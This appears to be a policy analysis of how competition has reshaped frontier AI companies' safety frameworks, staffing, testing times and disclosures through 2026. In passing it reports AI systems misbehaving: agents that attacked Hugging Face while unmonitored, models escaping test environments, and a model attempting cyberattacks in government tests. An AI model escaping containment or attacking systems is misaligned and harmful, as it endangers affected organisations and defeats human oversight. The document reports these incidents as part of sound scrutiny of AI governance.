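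A similar problem arose with AI research. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating it. Anthropic also wrote that ruling this out confidently was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A company has a conflict of interest when it makes a subjective judgment about whether to impose a large burden on itself.

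Anthropic's record gives this argument mixed support. By its account, it put the safeguards in place even though the biology results were unclear. It also published a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it had decided the model was below the relevant threshold. So the old rules didn't prevent caution when the burden was manageable. The temptation could have been stronger at future levels, whose safeguards might be much harder to put in place.

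Dropping the duty to pause makes it easier for Anthropic to report honestly that a model has crossed a threshold, but it also means the finding has much less effect. Anthropic could have kept the duty and dealt with the conflict of interest by letting an outside body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Instead, version 3.0 provides for outside experts, who have since included METR, to comment publicly on Risk Reports. They can embarrass the company but can't stop a model. Their review is compulsory only if a report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions, or, since April 2026, if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

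Williams and Freund, who analyzed version 3.0 for the research group GovAI, valued the Roadmap and Risk Reports for making Anthropic more transparent, but noted that both still rely mostly on what the company reports about itself. They mainly feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. They hoped those companies would copy the new reports instead, and thought the net effect would depend on how other companies responded and how Anthropic carried out the policy.

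### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then, and as of December 2, 2026, the latest version was 3.4, dated July 8 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 as mostly clarifications, but some later changes affect when its promises apply.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made one way of crossing its threshold for automated AI research harder to meet between versions 3.1 and 3.4. Version 3.1 required AI progress to be double the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help. Version 3.4 also requires it to be double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much. Suppose progress once ran at 10 units a year and would now have slowed to 5 without AI tools, but stays at 10 with them. Version 3.1 could have counted this as crossing the threshold because 10 is twice 5, but under version 3.4 progress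 would have to reach 20.

Anthropic gave a reason for raising the threshold that was unrelated to competition. It wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and if AI only offsets a slowdown, progress may not speed up. This is a fair point, but the same threshold determines which models count as highly capable, so the promises to delay and the required outside review also take effect later.

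A change in May lowered the damage required to meet the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons but raised the capability a model must have. Version 3.1 covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The threshold now covers weapons about as destructive as the pandemic or worse, but the model must be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

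Other edits affect who can check Anthropic's work. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to order outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which makes the reviews more independent of management. In July it committed to disclosing every redaction in a public Risk Report. The same version requires Anthropic to give the full report to at least 200 employees, rather than to everyone with regular clearance, a change it attributed to its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Limiting access is a normal security measure, but it means fewer people can notice a misleading omission.

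### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the High level in one of these areas, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If it reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also have them during development.

Version 2, published as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April of that year, contains a competitor clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements in that area. It must meet four conditions:

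- It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI needs strong evidence about a rival before it can relax its safeguards, while under Anthropic's appendix, the company must delay only if it has strong evidence about its rivals. OpenAI's wording is therefore more cautious when nobody knows what competitors are doing. However, Anthropic has promised to keep its existing biological safeguards regardless of what rivals do, whereas OpenAI could reduce safeguards it already has.

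The last condition is also weak when a rival has almost no protections, because OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective. Only the condition on overall risk would then prevent a large reduction, and OpenAI assesses that risk itself.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is "the baseline risk from other deployments". OpenAI's policy does not require the company to acknowledge publicly that it relied on this factor. The group could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because similar models were already available, and outsiders might never learn why.

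OpenAI and Anthropic both measure some biological risks against a fixed baseline, which works against a race to the bottom. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice to make a known biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. If the baselines were updated as new models were released, each dangerous model would make the next one look less dangerous, because the next one would add less to what people could already do. A fixed baseline prevents this, but a company can still respond weakly once it finds that a model is over the threshold.

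There is no sign that OpenAI has used the competitor clause, which it would have had to announce. It may have had an occasion to use it in 2026 with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in government tests. It isn't public whether the model reached OpenAI's High level, but its release shows that the clause describes a realistic situation.

### The first Critical model

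On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was developing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

The written rule required OpenAI to "halt further development", not just slow it, until it had specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. Instead, OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and let some of the rest continue. OpenAI could argue that the new requirements specified those safeguards, or that it had not yet confirmed Astra's level, which it did on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026).

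In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would probably update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, noted that the company had not yet specified how it would respond at that level. OpenAI had still not made the planned update when Astra reached Critical.

The company did accept a delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing required for the activity it covered. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" and didn't mention its rivals or the competitor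 clause.

OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the decision to Astra's abilities and to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible for the attack because it had underestimated what the model could do. Both reasons are based on experience, but outside pressure may also have contributed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the leading developers were under growing scrutiny after models had escaped their test environments. OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement by early December 2026, so the competitor clause remains in effect.

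OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with laws in California and the European Union. This document limits how much OpenAI could gain by using the exception for careless rivals in its Preparedness Framework. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and its passage on accepting risk has no such exception. It also defines risk more broadly, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people, while the Preparedness Framework concerns harm to thousands. OpenAI still decides what risk is acceptable, but it would have to satisfy both documents.

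### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project that used Google's AI to analyze drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, technology whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms. On February 4, 2025, Google replaced its AI principles with a version that has no such list and instead promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

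Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the new principles in a blog post. They wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. The post, published a week before Vance's speech in Paris, clearly frames AI development as a race.

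Commercial competition is another possible explanation. In late 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to American defense agencies, Anthropic began offering Claude to them through the data company Palantir, and OpenAI partnered with the weapons maker Anduril on drone defenses. Google risked losing contracts to all three. Both explanations involve rivals, but in this one Google feared its own loss rather than America's.

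The pledge limited how people may use AI, and Google never relied on it to find dangerous capabilities. Its removal is therefore weaker evidence about safety testing than the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI. It does show that a large company would withdraw a prominent promise and cite global competition as a reason.

### Competitors in the Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks

Google DeepMind published the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework on the day Google removed the weapons pledge. DeepMind argued that some safeguards have much less value to society unless all the leading developers adopt them. It presented these safeguards as recommendations to the industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic made the same collective action argument the basis of its policy a year later. DeepMind did not set conditions like OpenAI's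 for relying on this argument.

In the framework it published the same week, Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of several catastrophes, such as the spread of a biological weapon, if it couldn't reduce the risk. On a plain reading, a model doesn't uniquely enable an attack that a rival's model already makes possible. Meta could then continue without invoking an exception, because its model would not have reached the highest level of risk.

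xAI chose a numerical test in its August 2025 framework. It would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests in its tests. A rival's behavior doesn't make that test any easier to pass. But a fixed number is useful only if the test questions are good, and a model that refuses 96% of dangerous requests will still help an attacker who is willing to ask repeatedly.

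### Changes blamed on rivals and changes based on experience

The table lists the main changes and the reason each company gave.

| Pledge | Old wording, in brief | New wording, in brief | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exception, October 2024 | Loosen limits only in an extreme emergency | May lower safeguards if another developer is dangerously careless | Rivals: its own added risk would be small |
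| Anthropic's testing schedule, October 2024 | Every three months | Every six months, or after a fourfold increase in effective computing power | Experience: rushed tests were worse |
| Google's weapons pledge, February 2025 | Will not pursue AI for weapons | Human oversight and respect for international law | Rivals: global competition for AI leadership |
| OpenAI's safeguards, April 2025 | No clause on rivals | May reduce them if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Rivals: the baseline risk would already be higher |
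| Anthropic's ASL-3 security, May 2025 | Excludes highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Excludes all sophisticated insiders | Analysis: theft by insiders adds little to these risks |
| Anthropic's pause commitment, February 2026 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead or all its rivals are careful | Mainly rivals; also unclear tests and politics |
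| Anthropic's strongest security, February 2026 | Higher safety levels, largely undefined | About RAND Level 4, as a recommendation to the industry | Rivals, and the difficulty of acting alone |
| Anthropic's outside reviews, April 2026 | The trust had no power to order a review | The trust can order one and must approve the reviewers | None beyond a description of the change |

Every change that the companies justified by citing rivals let them be less careful in some situation. The changes they based on experience or analysis loosened some rules and tightened others. Anthropic tested less often and excluded more insiders from its security standard, but in 2024 it added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and in 2025 it added one for more advanced weapons development. Rivals can sometimes make a policy safer too, since Anthropic now promises to try to match any competitor's better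 safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost.

The reasons companies give for changing a policy may not be the real ones. They may understate the role of competition, because learning from experience sounds better than falling behind. They could also blame competition when they drop a rule that was simply expensive. Without rivals, Anthropic would still have had trouble with unclear tests, and it might have rewritten its thresholds. But it would have had far less reason to give up the pause commitment, because a pause would only have delayed its work. Competition is therefore the likely reason for that change, and it is also the reason Anthropic gave, which makes this the strongest case in the policies of competition weakening a safeguard.

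After dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic still delayed its next frontier model by six weeks on November 30, 2026 to improve its safeguards, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The company's policy promises delays only for models that can automate or greatly speed up AI research, so a need for better safeguards against hacking would not have triggered one. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, although one day's trading is weak evidence of what a longer pause would cost.

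Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Under the 2023 policy, a missing safeguard alone would have kept the model back. The decision now depends on whether Anthropic's leaders are satisfied, and they will decide knowing how close their competitors are.

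## Testimony from staff who left and staff who stayed

Safety staff can describe pressure that doesn't appear in published policies, such as a refused request for computer chips. Since 2024, several have left OpenAI and Anthropic and publicly explained why. Few cited competition, and they more often blamed their leaders, the company's culture or the rush from one launch to the next. Many colleagues who stayed did blame competition.

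### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), Leike said they wanted to solve the problem by mid-2027. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where compute is the chip capacity used to train and run models.

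OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. After Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to the promised 20% of computing power. Executives also routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets.

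The promise was vague enough that OpenAI could have given the team very little without clearly breaking it. One of Kahn's sources said the company never explained how to count the 20%. If OpenAI spread a fifth of its July 2023 computing power evenly over four years, the team would get 5% of that total each year. If OpenAI's capacity then doubled, the team's share would fall to 2.5% of the new total. Tech Brew, summarizing a New Yorker investigation, reported that the team got about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI might have argued that most of the computing power would come in the fourth year, but it closed the team within the first year.

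When he resigned, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. He didn't name a rival. OpenAI competes through its products, but even a company without rivals would be tempted to give its computing power to whatever earns money.

Kahn's sources gave another explanation, which has little to do with competition. In November 2023 Sutskever, who was on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said the chip shortage got worse after that, because the team had lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

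Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that "we need to keep elevating our safety work". They wanted more testing of models in development and less theorizing about future ones. Altman was still unenthusiastic about the older kind of research in 2026, when he told the New Yorker that his "vibes" didn't fit much of traditional AI safety, according to Tech Brew. An executive who doubts the value of a research program may give it too few chips even if the company has no rivals.

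Goldman (2024) relayed a report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. Some of the work continued. When the New Yorker asked to speak with researchers on existential safety, an OpenAI representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing". But a few months later, OpenAI employees who signed an open letter gave job titles such as "Research Scientist, Alignment" and "Misalignment Preparedness". When the work is spread out, nobody has a separate budget to defend, and outsiders can't check whether the work gets a fifth of any resource.

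### Reasons for leaving

| Who left | When | Main reason given | Does it name competition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | April 2024 | Lost trust in leaders to handle AGI responsibly | No |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety came second to products | Not directly |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | October 2024 | More independence and freedom to publish | No |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI | Announced January 2025 | The race to AGI is a "risky gamble" | Yes |
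| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT, which she compared to Facebook's mistakes | No, commercial incentives |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | Pressure to set aside what matters most | Doesn't say where the pressure came from |
| Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI | July 2026 | No public reason known | No |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI could cause human extinction, and companies aren't acting responsibly | Indirectly, through a letter he signed in July |
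| David Robinson, OpenAI | October 2026 | Too little care as the company rushes between launches | Not directly |

Adler's statement is the clearest about racing. He made it the same week that the Chinese company DeepSeek impressed the industry with a new model. Altman called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and said he would move up some of OpenAI's releases in response, according to Fortune (2025). Earlier releases leave less time for testing, though they don't necessarily mean less of it gets done.

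Brundage had advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for AGI. A timeline in *Someone Else Will* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "Neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready". OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team when he left, although it offered to support his research elsewhere. In February 2026 it also closed its 16-month-old Mission Alignment team, but the team's former head, Joshua Achiam, stayed at the company.

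That month's resignations drew attention because they came close together. Barrett's *AI safety shake-up* (2026) describes researchers who built safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigning within a week. *Why are AI leaders fleeing?* (2026) groups these resignations with exits from xAI. But senior people leave companies for many reasons, so an exit from xAI is weak evidence about its safety work unless the person who left says why.

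Heidecke, who had run OpenAI's safety systems for two years, left during a reorganization. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company's safety teams now answer to Mia Glaese, who holds the new post of vice president of research and safety. This was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader. The arrangement could help safety staff influence a model while it is still in training, a goal Altman and Brockman stated in 2024. It could also make safety staff less independent, because the same executive is responsible for the research and for objections to it.

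Coxon's resignation had its main effect outside Anthropic. ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports his warning that some developers think AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk then surged, helped by company chiefs who called for a slowdown over the same days.

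Robinson, who led the team's transparency work and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, probably had the best view of how OpenAI released its models. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he praised his former colleagues but wrote that "the company sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. Robinson argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable (*OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, Bot Mutiny, 2026).

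He mostly blamed a culture of trial and error. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay, adds that in three and a half years he never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. A company without rivals could have the same culture and the same hiring gap, but it would have less reason to rush.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also shelved the launch of an Astra model that week after the model failed its safety tests. So even if Robinson is right about the general level of care, failed safety tests could still stop a release.

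### What the company loses

A departure can weaken a team even if the company fills the vacancy. Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, which the company is now rewriting. His successors can read the text, but they may not know the reasons for its thresholds or which loophole an awkward sentence was meant to close. A team can also lose expertise while it is hiring. On September 10, less than a month before he left, Robinson was advertising for a safety transparency editor.

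The company also loses people who are willing and able to object. The Superalignment team still had about 25 members after Sutskever stopped working, but by most accounts in Kahn's reporting, none of them could win an argument about chips. Robinson came to believe pressure for safety had to come from outside OpenAI because staff were too rushed to consider major changes. If people who reach this conclusion leave, those who remain will on average be more comfortable with the company's pace, and the next objection will have fewer supporters.

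Warning signs are also harder to interpret without experienced staff. Robinson described an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down. Someone stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later. The delay may have had nothing to do with staffing, but an alarm is only useful if someone who understands it is available and has the authority to act on it.

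Some of the knowledge a company loses when staff leave stays in the industry. By July 2026, Leike and two other former OpenAI safety researchers, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov, were working at Anthropic. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who also left in 2024, was chief scientist at the startup Thinking Machines. Experts sometimes come back. Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI and later worked at the government's testing center, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September and sits on the committee with the final say on safety decisions.

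Competition for staff may even help safety. If careful researchers prefer careful employers, a company that neglects safety will lose them to a rival, which gives it a reason to improve. But that incentive didn't keep OpenAI's Superalignment team together. Anthropic gained expertise from the staff OpenAI lost, but that didn't help when OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face.

### The letter from current employees

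On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that attack, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, but it doesn't ask any company to slow down now. A copy of the signature list saved that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026).

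The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". This is much more explicit than most of the resignation statements, but it is about the pace of development, not about anyone cutting a test or weakening a safeguard.

At least 15 of the 70 public comments mention a race or competition, usually as a future danger, but three clearly describe its effect on safety work today. Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, wrote that companies seem "constrained by competition to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic said he had seen how the pace of AI puts pressure on companies to cut corners on safety. His colleague Grace Atwood wrote that safety gets "momentary attention" before everyone returns to the race. None of the three gives an example, and it isn't clear from their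 job titles whether they took part in safety decisions.

Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic and is closer to the work, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months" and will eventually meet problems that need more time. Perez stayed, but his complaint resembles that of Robinson, who left. Perez doesn't mention rivals, and fast progress would also strain a monopoly's safety team unless the monopoly chose to go slower.

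The letter is an unusual employee protest because the employers supported it. Amodei signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing therefore carried little risk for many employees, although 267 of the first 1,134 signers remained anonymous.

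Companies and their staff also have a reason to blame competition. An employee who thinks competition forces every company to rush can keep working at one with a clear conscience, and the company can agree without admitting a mistake. People who have just resigned have a reason to blame their employer, because that makes the resignation easier to justify. Staff who stayed and staff who left may be describing the same rush but disagreeing about who is responsible.

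Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, cites experts who make the collective action argument Anthropic used when it dropped its pause commitment. The signatories differ about which rivals matter. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought American companies could coordinate fairly easily and saw a race with China as the greater danger. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while others advanced.

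The number of signatures is weak evidence of how common these views are. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, relays an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed on the first day, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, because it divides signatories from all of Google by a much smaller workforce. Employees who didn't sign may not have disagreed, since some may not have seen the letter and others may have wanted something stronger. An anonymous survey of all the safety staff at each company would be better evidence, especially if it included questions about whether a deadline had ever shortened their tests and who had set it.

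### Contracts, shares and base rates

Until 2024, former OpenAI employees had a strong financial reason to stay quiet. Kahn reports that OpenAI's exit agreements forbade departing employees to criticize the company and allowed it to take back shares they had already earned. Employees who refused to sign were told they would lose their shares too. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

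This makes it hard to compare departures over time. Someone who left quietly in 2023 may have been as worried as Robinson was in 2026. If speaking out has become less risky, public criticism could increase even though conditions inside the company are no worse. Owning shares can still influence what people say, because current staff with valuable shares lose money if their warnings hurt the company, while former staff at a rival may gain.

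Current employees have other ways to raise concerns, at least formally. OpenAI created an anonymous hotline for them, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. But in the fall of 2026, OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The dismissals may have been justified, and Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch's story on Robinson's resignation reported no connection between it and the dismissals. They could still make other researchers more cautious about sharing concerns outside their team.

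According to an article in Lawfare, the departures are themselves a warning. It reasons that if Leike and Kokotajlo really thought AI was so dangerous, they would have given up perhaps the best position for making it safer only if OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to safety work. This inference is too strong, because Leike soon found similar work at Anthropic. Those who left are also not a representative sample, since employees who thought OpenAI's safety work was adequate had less reason to resign and almost none to write an essay about it.

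Departures are common at fast-growing technology companies, so it matters whether safety staff leave more often than others. *OpenAI's Executive Exodus and the Organizational Cost of Safety Culture Failure* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that OpenAI lost twelve executives in 2026, including Brad Lightcap and Fidji Simo, who worked in business and products. Robinson considered himself one of the company's longest-serving employees after only three and a half years. With this much turnover, a few safety resignations a year would not be surprising.

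The losses of 2024 are harder to explain as ordinary turnover. Fortune (2024) reported that nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on AGI safety had left by that August. A team that lost 20% of its members every year and replaced none of them would take about three years to shrink by half. OpenAI's team shrank by nearly that much in far less time. But Kokotajlo, who had left that April, could not speak for everyone's reasons, and the count excludes some of the company's safety work, such as preventing everyday misuse.

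A more recent count would need to include new hires as well as departures, and compare them with the company's growth. Suppose a company's safety staff grows from 50 to 200 while its total workforce grows from 1,000 to 10,000. The safety staff's share of the workforce has fallen from 5% to 2%. That share could be misleading if most of the new employees work in sales, since they don't create more models to test. The number of safety staff per major release, or per researcher training new models, would better measure whether they can keep up.

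## What testing and disclosure look like in practice

The time testers get with a new model is a more direct sign of whether they can keep up than the size of their team. At OpenAI, testing time seems to have fallen sharply by early 2025. In 2026, some of the hardest tests became too easy for the newest models. Companies now publish long reports about their testing, but outsiders who read the private version of Anthropic's latest report found parts of it less reassuring than the public version.

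### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers with new models from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some testers now had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. A tester with one week would probably have missed them.

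OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations faster. Johannes Heidecke, who then led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, The Decoder reports. Faster testing without lost thoroughness is plausible for fixed lists of questions, which a computer can ask and grade overnight, but less so for open-ended probing. If OpenAI had spent 20 of GPT-4's 26 weeks of testing on routine tests and six on probing, making the routine tests 40 times faster would have cut them to half a week, but the total would still have been six and a half weeks. To finish in one week, OpenAI would also have had to cut or automate most of the probing.

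GPT-4 may be an unfair comparison, since it was a bigger step than most later releases and OpenAI could reuse existing tests on those later models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT set off the commercial race. It was therefore willing to spend six months on testing when it had little competition, but it also needed more time because it had little experience.

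Testers don't always get the version released to the public. A former technical employee criticized OpenAI for testing checkpoints, which are intermediate versions still in development. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

Another dispute was about fine-tuning, in which testers give a model extra training, for example on virology, to measure the most help it could give a determined attacker. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini mentions such a result only for GPT-4o, an older model. Days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports a complaint from Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, that the new version no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. OpenAI also stopped testing models before release for their ability to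 persuade or manipulate people, and planned to rely on its terms of service and on monitoring instead. An outside safety researcher thought this reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release.

### Missing and late safety reports

On April 14, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests and limitations. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", in a story excerpted by AllSides (2025). OpenAI did have more capable models, but a company that decides which of its models count as frontier can also decide which ones get a public safety report. SplxAI, a company that sells attack testing for AI systems, then tested GPT-4.1 and found it three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse, CyberScoop reports. SplxAI has a commercial interest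 in finding problems, but OpenAI had published no safety report to compare with SplxAI's results.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on March 25, 2025, and published a safety report about three weeks later. This was clearly a frontier model, but Google justified the delay by calling the release "experimental". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Goldman and Kahn that she saw an "emerging pattern" of companies releasing models well before the promised documentation, or without any.

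The evidence on whether these delays grew or shrank in 2026 is incomplete. Since January 1, California has required developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, which should have made omissions rarer. But the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a developer can still argue that a model falls outside it. Some disclosures were prompt. For example, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on June 9, three days before the Commerce Department restricted access to the model. Measuring the trend properly would require the dates of every release and its report, including releases that the company didn't consider frontier models.

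Prompt publication doesn't help when a company hasn't noticed a problem, and some of the longest disclosure delays in 2026 came from such problems. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers for dangerous content. Anthropic disclosed the gap after finding it and raised an earlier estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

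### Scoring companies on their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden administration from July 2023. The scores reflect what each company had publicly disclosed. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places with at least 60% each.

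These percentages measure visible compliance. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft, but some of them may have had good security that they didn't describe, which can be sensible because the details could help thieves. The researchers also found many of the promises so vague that it was unclear what would fulfill them, and nobody had set up a way to monitor them. They scored the companies only once, so the results don't show whether compliance was rising or falling.

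Companies that signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 each promised to publish a safety framework, which is easy to check. Twenty companies eventually signed, and Williams and Freund counted 12 with a framework by early 2026. The promise not to deploy a model whose risk is intolerable is much harder to check, because each company sets its own threshold and, in most cases, decides whether its model has crossed it.

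SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies against good risk management practice rather than their own promises, and the scores are much lower. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both scored higher in its first ratings, in October 2024. OpenAI's 33% is far below its 83% for keeping promises mostly because the two scores measure different things. A company can keep most of its vague promises and still manage risk badly by the standards of an older industry.

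### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, assign the grades using public material and the companies' survey answers. The table gives the overall grades for the last two editions and the 2026 grades in the two areas closest to testing and disclosure.

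| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, 2026 | Information sharing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | D | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | D- |

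Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four received a lower grade the second time and only Meta received a higher one. Some of the changes may be tiny, since OpenAI's 2026 score of 2.28 was just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. The three leaders also got better grades for sharing information than for assessing risk, so in the panel's view they are better at describing their safety work than at finding out how dangerous their models are.

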